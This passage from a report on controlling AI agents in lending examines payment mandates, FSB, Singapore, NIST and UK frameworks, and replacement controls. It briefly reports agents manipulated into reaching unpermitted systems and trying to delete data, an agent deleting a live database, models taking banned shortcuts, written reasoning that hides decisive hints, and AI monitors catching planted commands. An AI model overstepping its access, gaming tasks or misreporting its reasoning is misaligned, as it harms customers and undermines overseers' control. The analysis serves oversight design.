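Consumers who let an agent shop for them need similar limits. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do. The merchant receives a checkout mandate for the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate for the money.

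If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. If not, the process has three steps:

1. The user signs an "open" mandate, which sets conditions for the purchase.
2. The agent finds a purchase and signs a "closed" mandate for it.
3. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

The third step must run in deterministic code, even if a company uses a language model elsewhere. The companies outside the agent can therefore refuse a purchase that exceeds the agent's authority.

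AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes both kinds of cap that the card lender needs. An "amount range" limits each payment, and a "budget" limits the total when an agent can pay repeatedly. Checking the budget requires a running total of earlier payments, because the mandate shows only the maximum.

Other conditions can restrict the merchants, the dates and the exact items and quantities. A quantity condition could prevent the dog food mistake described earlier, in which an agent ordered 101 two-packs instead of two boxes. The merchant would reject the order because it did not match the quantity in the mandate. But the shopping agent also drafts the mandate, so the check fails if the agent writes "101" there and the user doesn't notice.

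AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the mandates in its documentation last one hour. A short expiry helps if someone takes control of the agent, but an hour may be too long for software that acts quickly, since Knight lost its money in less time than that.

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a page from a banking industry standards group, criticises AP2 for offering no way to revoke an agent's authority while it is running. It also says that AP2 does not record which policy permitted a payment, and concludes that there is no evidence for settling disputes. BIAN is promoting its own protocol, and the page uses mandate names from AP2's first version, which *Agents of Commerce* describes. The claim about evidence is too strong for the current version, in which signed mandates and receipts can show what the user authorised. Revocation is the more serious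 concern, because a user who changes their mind should not have to wait for a mandate to expire.

The current version of AP2 also does not standardise how one shopping agent can pass part of its authority to another. A user's main agent might need to do this when hiring a specialist agent to book flights, for example.

Mandates protect the person who delegates, so they would not have helped the cardholder, who never authorised the lender's agent to do anything. They could help with the customer's own agent. If a budgeting agent accepts a payment plan, the lender needs to know whose agent it is and whether it may agree to a lower limit.

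Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding" for the first question, which links an agent to a legally responsible person or company without necessarily making that identity public. Certificates could add information, such as which tools the agent can use. However, stored identities can leak, and certificates can create false confidence. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe, now TrustArc, were less trustworthy than those without one.

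Identifiers are also useful only if other companies recognise them. The lender can cap its own agent's cuts now, but it cannot reliably identify customers' agents until enough companies share a standard.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

Every order has a price and a quantity, so a trading firm can add up its exposure before it sends the next one. The lender can add up credit cuts in the same way, but the total is a poor measure of harm to customers. A $300 cut matters much more to someone who needs the card for a repair that day than to someone who rarely uses it. The requirement to leave $500 of available credit helps, but $500 will not cover every emergency.

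Fairness is harder to measure because it depends on a pattern across many customers. If one ethnic group holds 20% of the lender's accounts but receives 40% of the cuts, every cut could still be within the caps, and the difference might have a legitimate explanation. The lender may not see the pattern, because US rules generally stop card lenders from asking applicants about their race. It could estimate each group's rate of cuts and investigate a large gap, but it could not program the account system to reject individual cuts as unfair.

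Consent has no good measure either. Software can record that a customer tapped "accept" and how long the screen was open, but not whether they understood that their limit would fall. In medicine, Utah's pilot restricts which drugs the AI may renew and for how long. These restrictions are useful but do not measure danger, since 30 days of a blood thinner can harm a patient more than 90 days of a statin.

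Trading has the same problem, because a firm cannot recognise market manipulation from the size of one order. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to run automated surveillance across all their trading instead of relying on pre-trade limits to catch manipulation. Alerts must be available by the next trading day, and compliance staff must assess suspicious cases. The lender could monitor fairness similarly, by comparing groups of customers each week and having someone investigate the differences. This would come too late for some customers, so the lender would need to correct past decisions as well as improve its rules.

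Incentives differ as well. Knight lost its own money, which gives other trading firms a strong reason to set tight limits even without a regulator. If the card lender's caps are too loose, most of the harm falls on customers, while the lender may reduce its own credit losses. The managers who benefit from more cuts should therefore not set the caps. The compliance team would be a better choice, if it has the authority to refuse an increase.

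## Revised frameworks from regulators and standards bodies

Official bodies have begun to recommend controls much like the card lender's caps and triggers. Several published advice on agents in 2026, nearly all of it voluntary. They rely on different mixes of limits, monitoring software and people who step in at selected points, and none expects a person to approve every action.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

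The Financial Stability Board gives lenders the fullest advice. It took comments on its June draft until 22 July and published the final version on 15 October 2026. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* places the consultation in the context of growing concern about cybersecurity, prompted partly by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final practices, which cover the same subjects as those in the draft. Four apply to the whole organisation and cover matters such as strategy and accountability. The other eight apply to individual AI systems, from the first risk assessment through data, testing and human oversight to dealings with outside suppliers.

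The practices are not binding. In June the Financial Stability Board called them a "menu", with fuller measures for large firms and critical uses, and noted that following them would not excuse a firm from local law. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects them to influence supervisors anyway. That seems likely, since a supervisor who asks the card lender how it controls its agent needs something to compare the answer with, and the main US guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, does not cover agents.

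Under the draft, a bank's board of directors and senior managers first set boundaries for AI, which could include a ban on "fully automated decision-making in critical business areas". A bank that adopted this suggestion might not let an agent cut credit limits. Its underwriters would still make those decisions, and the weaknesses of human review would remain.

Where a bank allows an agent to act, the Financial Stability Board's draft calls for overseers to have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". This improves on the EU AI Act, which has no provision on incentives. The draft recommends rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, recording when they override the AI, and investigating if they approve everything. Cigna did nearly the opposite when it sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. But neither the draft nor the Act lists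 time to review as a requirement.

### Six forms of oversight

In the draft, the Financial Stability Board describes six common forms of human oversight and leaves the choice to each firm. The last two columns apply them to the overnight cut from $8,000 to $6,000.

| Form | Who does what | At the card lender | Could it have prevented the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | An underwriter approves each cut | Yes, if the underwriter refused |
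| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor, for example by raising alerts | A second system alerts night staff to unusual cuts | Only if the cut waits for their answer |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary | An underwriter takes over when the agent reports low confidence | Only if the agent stops and waits |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its guardrails | The head of card accounts sets a $500 cap | Yes, if software enforces the cap |
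| Kill switch | People halt the system or restrict it | Staff shut the agent down | Only if they already had a reason to |
| Contestability | The affected person appeals | The customer asks for the limit back | No, but it could reverse the cut |

The draft's example of a human in the loop is approval of a health insurance claim, where accuracy may matter more than speed. This is a poor example because Cigna's doctors also formally approved each denial. The form of oversight describes only a person's place in the process, so a firm can choose the strictest form even if nobody reads the files.

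"Human-on-the-loop" is also a looser standard here than the causal test that Baum and Laux proposed. They would call the underwriter a gate for that action if the agent reports low confidence and waits, but only a switch if it reports low confidence and carries on. The lender could describe both designs to its supervisor as "human-on-the-loop", although only the first would have kept the customer's limit in place overnight.

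The Financial Stability Board recommends "human-in-command" for highly autonomous systems such as agents. This is sensible, but the protection comes from the guardrails. If an agent has no cap on the cuts it can make, the manager in command may be able to monitor it but has little control over it.

### Approval triggers and "synthetic employees"

Two of the changes between June and October concern agents directly. The Express Tribune reports that the Financial Stability Board strengthened its advice after feedback on the draft and growing interest from financial firms. The Board now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

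The idea of a trigger predates October. In June, the Financial Stability Board suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval because they are high-risk or outside the agent's original scope. For agents that carry out financial transactions, it suggested approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, restricted access to payment systems and an audit trail. The October change therefore looks more like a change of emphasis than a new control.

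The card lender could follow the advice on transactions and still harm its customer, because cutting a credit limit moves no money. The cut would need approval only if the lender classed it as high-risk. A manager thinking about the lender's losses might not class it that way, since a lower limit reduces how much the lender can lose. The draft tells boards to consider the impact on customers when they set boundaries for AI, but each firm decides how much weight to give that impact.

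The other change removed the phrase "synthetic employees". The June draft had advised firms with a growing number of agents to adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as such. The comparison has some merit, because an employee has a personal login, a manager, a spending limit and a last day at work, and the lender's delegation gave its agent a version of all four.

JPMorgan Chase objected to the phrase in its response to the consultation. It accepted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on employees, but wanted firms to focus on the capabilities they need, such as knowing which person, software or other agent started, approved or supervised an agent, and tracing what it did. The final text drops the phrase and warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to The Express Tribune.

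JPMorgan had the better argument, because comparing agents with employees works well for responsibility, which is how the UK's competition regulator uses it, but is a poor guide to behaviour. An underwriter reprimanded for messaging a customer at 2 a.m. would know not to do it at 3 a.m. either, but the lender cannot assume that an agent would. Incentives designed for people can also backfire, as the small fine did in the office purchasing test.

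In a case study in the final report, DIGIT describes tests at a large life insurance company in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A lender should test whether an agent can be manipulated in these ways before connecting it to customer accounts. Such tests can find serious problems, though the case study does not show how many they miss.

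### Using AI to watch agents

In the draft, the Financial Stability Board acknowledges that people cannot monitor all of agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. It proposes, among other measures, having AI do some of the monitoring. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the Board calls one version of this "AI as a judge", in which one AI system oversees the performance of others.

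The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's coding test, where an automated check stopped 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. That check could block a command by itself. But if a monitor only alerts an underwriter, the underwriter can still make the wrong decision, and someone has to read all the false alarms.

Suppose the card lender's monitor checks all 20,000 daily actions, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 89 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the 19,900 harmless ones. As before, underwriters stop 70% of the harmful actions they see, and each can review 160 cases a day.

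alerts = 89 + 199 = 288

underwriters needed = 288 ÷ 160 = 1.8

harmful actions stopped = 89 × 0.70 ≈ 62

This is slightly better than the approval triggers in the earlier calculation, which stopped 56 harmful actions with 2.5 underwriters. But if the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, it produces 1,084 alerts a day and the lender needs 6.8 underwriters. A lender can therefore tell very little about the cost of a monitor if the vendor advertises how much harm it catches but leaves out the false-alarm rate. The 89% may not hold for lending, because the planted commands were meant to be obvious and an unfair limit cut usually looks ordinary.

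Monitors can also share faults. The Financial Stability Board warns in the draft that firms relying on the same few AI models may all start to behave alike. Its warning is about markets, but it also applies to monitoring. If ten banks buy monitors built on one model, all ten monitors could miss the same kind of bad action.

### Testing, records and the customer

In its draft, the Financial Stability Board calls the assessment of agents "a live area of research", since a firm must judge both whether the agent reached its goal and whether the actions it took were appropriate. This is the right standard for the agent that cut the limits of customers with pharmacy bills, because that agent would have passed a test of results alone. The draft offers red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and routine checks on specific actions, but no established method for scoring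 an agent's whole sequence of actions.

According to the draft, some large banks keep a central inventory that records which tools each agent can use and what guardrails apply to it. Some banks with less AI keep their inventories in spreadsheets. A few of the large banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries, so that several departments can reuse it. Certification is similar to the approval given to a validated model, but it could easily go out of date, so a new standing instruction from a manager should suspend the certificate.

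The Financial Stability Board also recommends detailed records. For an agent, these may include its reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and its own view of whether it succeeded. Ramasamy, who responded to the consultation as an individual, asked for a distinction between a "generated rationale" and a "verified explanation". The distinction matters because Young's experiments suggest that records of an agent's reasoning are mostly evidence of what the agent wrote.

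Ramasamy raised a second problem that the draft does not solve. Banks tend to list models, validate them and assign responsibility for them one at a time, so nobody clearly owns the risks that arise where one AI component passes work to another. The card lender's failed payroll check was this kind of problem, and a validator could have approved each component separately without noticing it.

The draft is weakest on customer protection, which is unsurprising for a body mainly concerned with financial stability. It suggests that firms may tell people when AI might materially influence a decision about them, and about any right to an explanation or an appeal. Firms may also "consider" letting people ask for human help or a review. US credit law or the GDPR would give the cardholder stronger rights than any of these measures.

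### Singapore, NIST and Berkeley

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and recommends that organisations in any sector limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it, keep people meaningfully accountable, test and monitor the agent, and give its users enough information and training to use it responsibly. Keeping people accountable includes setting checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly one that is high-stakes or irreversible.

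Software can check whether an action is irreversible more easily than whether it is risky, because it can usually distinguish a deletion from an edit. A check for irreversibility would have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted a live database. It would have done little for the cardholder, because the account system would have treated the limit cut as reversible.

In the US, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework dates from 2023 and is also voluntary. It groups a firm's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These are general enough to cover an agent but include few instructions for controlling one. In February 2026, NIST began a separate initiative on standards for agents, much of which concerns security and how agents identify themselves to other systems. The Financial Stability Board's draft cites NIST as one of the organisations still developing best practice in this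 area.

Better identification would help the lender deal with customers' own agents, but it would not have prevented the overnight cut, because the lender knew which agent made the cut and that agent had permission.

The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, published in February 2026 by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, is an attempt to extend NIST's older framework to AI agents. It keeps the framework's four functions and adds advice specific to agents, including oversight that depends on how autonomous they are. A bank that already organises its work around NIST's framework could adopt the profile fairly easily. Adoption is voluntary, and the profile is not by itself evidence that the recommended controls reduce harm.

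### Conduct rules and a possible code in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how lenders treat customers, published a collection of examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, set out its approach to AI on 24 November and updated the examples on 1 December. *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples from supervision, contact with industry and the FCA's AI Lab, which includes a live testing scheme and a sandbox for experiments. Such examples are useful to a firm that wants to do well, but they create no new duty.

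The FCA already has a strong rule in its Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. The duty applies whether or not anyone can identify a decision, a human decider or a model. If the card lender operated in the UK, the FCA could apply the duty to the six-hour deadline that began at 2:10 a.m., because it was plainly foreseeable that a customer would sleep through it. The four Friday cuts would be harder to judge one at a time, but the FCA could look at their combined effect on the customer.

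In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator opened a call for evidence for a statutory code. Courts must take such a code into account where it is relevant, but breaking it is not in itself unlawful. The UK's new rules on automated decisions depend on whether human involvement was "meaningful", so a code could help by specifying what a reviewer has to do and what record the company should keep. The regulator is still collecting views.

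The table compares these frameworks.

| Framework | What it puts in place of the human decider | Does it bind? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's final practices | Approval triggers, with more oversight of riskier uses | No | Where each firm sets its triggers |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Limits on autonomy and access, with approval checkpoints | No | Actions that software can undo but whose effects last |
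| NIST's work on agents | Standards for security and identity | No | Whether an authorised action is a good one |
| Berkeley's profile | Oversight that depends on the agent's autonomy | No | Whether the controls reduce harm in practice |
| FCA's approach | Existing duties to customers, with examples | The duties do, the examples do not | How much harm from an agent is foreseeable |
| UK data protection code | Not yet decided | Courts would have to consider it | Almost everything, until there is a draft |

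The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definition of an AI system covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy", so an agent that assesses creditworthiness can be a high-risk system. The Act's oversight duties would then apply to it from December 2027, but a lender would still have to work out how to oversee the agent effectively.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

The UK regulators who issued October's joint statement say existing law already applies to agents, and the head of the US Federal Trade Commission takes a similar view. Under this approach, a company that uses an agent is responsible for the results, and regulators should enforce the laws they have.

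Applying existing rules to AI agents works best when the rules depend on an effect. US lenders must send a notice when they cut an individual customer's credit limit, whether a person or an agent made the cut. The UK's Consumer Duty also depends on effects. The approach works less well for rules written around a person, such as the US commentary that calls for the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". The UK regulators concede in their March discussion paper that consumers may not know which organisation to contact when an agent causes harm. One regulator is also gathering evidence for a statutory code, so it evidently thinks that existing law needs some explanation.

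Large financial firms mostly want guidance that doesn't single out agents. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, broadly accepted the risks the Financial Stability Board had described, but in its letter of 21 July it asked for principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral guidance. The case for this is that agents change within months, so a rule about today's agents could soon be out of date. It is also that a small firm that uses AI to summarise documents should not face the same demands as a bank that lets AI move money.

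The letter went to Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board committee responsible for the work. Two weeks earlier, Bowman had argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). That approach makes sense only if supervisors can tell which uses are high-risk and examine those more closely.

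Technology-neutral wording can still assume that a person makes the decision. For example, a rule that requires a reviewer's reasons mentions no technology, but it fails when there is no reviewer. Current US guidance is not technology-neutral, because SR 26-2 excludes agents by name. Supporters of technology-neutral rules should want that exclusion removed, or at least replaced with a principle that applies to both credit scores and agents. The Financial Stability Board's draft is a reasonable compromise, with 12 general practices and a separate list of steps for generative and agentic AI.

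Others think agents require new duties. Artzt and deVadoss want legal duties to apply when a company decides to let an agent act without prior review. The National Consumer Law Center wants people to have the right to dispute any adverse action in which a company used an AI model. Both proposals would cover the overnight cut even if no court recognised a separate "decision" in it.

These writers accept more of existing law than their proposals might suggest. Artzt and deVadoss would still place the duty on the company, so they do not need to treat the agent as a legal person. The National Consumer Law Center would extend the US standard for credit notices to other fields, which implies that the standard works where it already applies.

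New duties are easiest to justify where a control has lost something that enforcement cannot restore, such as a record or timely notice. A regulator can already hold the card lender responsible for an unfair cut, but it cannot obtain a record of the failed payroll check if no rule required the lender to keep one. The customer also cannot appeal in time if the law gives the lender 30 days to send the notice. A duty to log an agent's actions and promptly tell customers about harmful ones would be narrow, and it would still make sense if another kind of software replaced the agent.

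### Replacements for each control

The last table matches each control to its main proposed replacement. Most of the evidence on these replacements is indirect, because many were proposed less than a year ago and the best tests come from coding or medicine.

| Control that fails | Proposed replacement | Where it appears | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal trigger that needs a human decision | A duty that depends on the effect on the customer | FCA's Consumer Duty (binding) | In force since 2023, but little evidence yet on agents |
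| Human review of every action | Approval triggers for risky actions | Financial Stability Board; Singapore (both voluntary) | No trial in lending; in a coding exercise, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw |
| Constant watching by staff | AI that monitors agents and alerts people | Financial Stability Board (voluntary) | An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands; an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real oversteps |
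| A clinician's independent review | Full review at first, then samples | Utah's agreement with Doctronic (binding on the company) | Physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals while they still reviewed every case |
| An explanation from the person who decided | Records of the agent's steps and reasoning | Financial Stability Board (voluntary) | Logs can show actions reliably; written reasoning acknowledged a decisive hint in 69.7% of cases |
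| A notice that depends on the source of the data | Specific reasons for any adverse decision | National Consumer Law Center's proposals (not law) | Long use in US credit, though examiners often find breaches |
| Validation by back-testing | Tests of the agent's actions as well as its results | Financial Stability Board (voluntary) | Trajectory reviews found banned shortcuts by all five models in one UK study; no method yet catches them all |
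| An underwriter's limited authority | Caps and restricted access, enforced by software | Financial Stability Board; Singapore (both voluntary) | Long required in trading; Knight Capital's losses show the cost of a missing cap, but nobody has tested caps on harm to borrowers |
| An appeal to someone who knows the case | Human review on request, with access to the log | GDPR Article 22(3) for the review (binding), but not for the log | Little; Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal |
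| A named employee who answers for the result | Company responsibility, with an identifier for each agent | UK consumer law (binding); Financial Stability Board and NIST for identifiers (voluntary) | A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake; no evidence yet that identifiers help customers get compensation |
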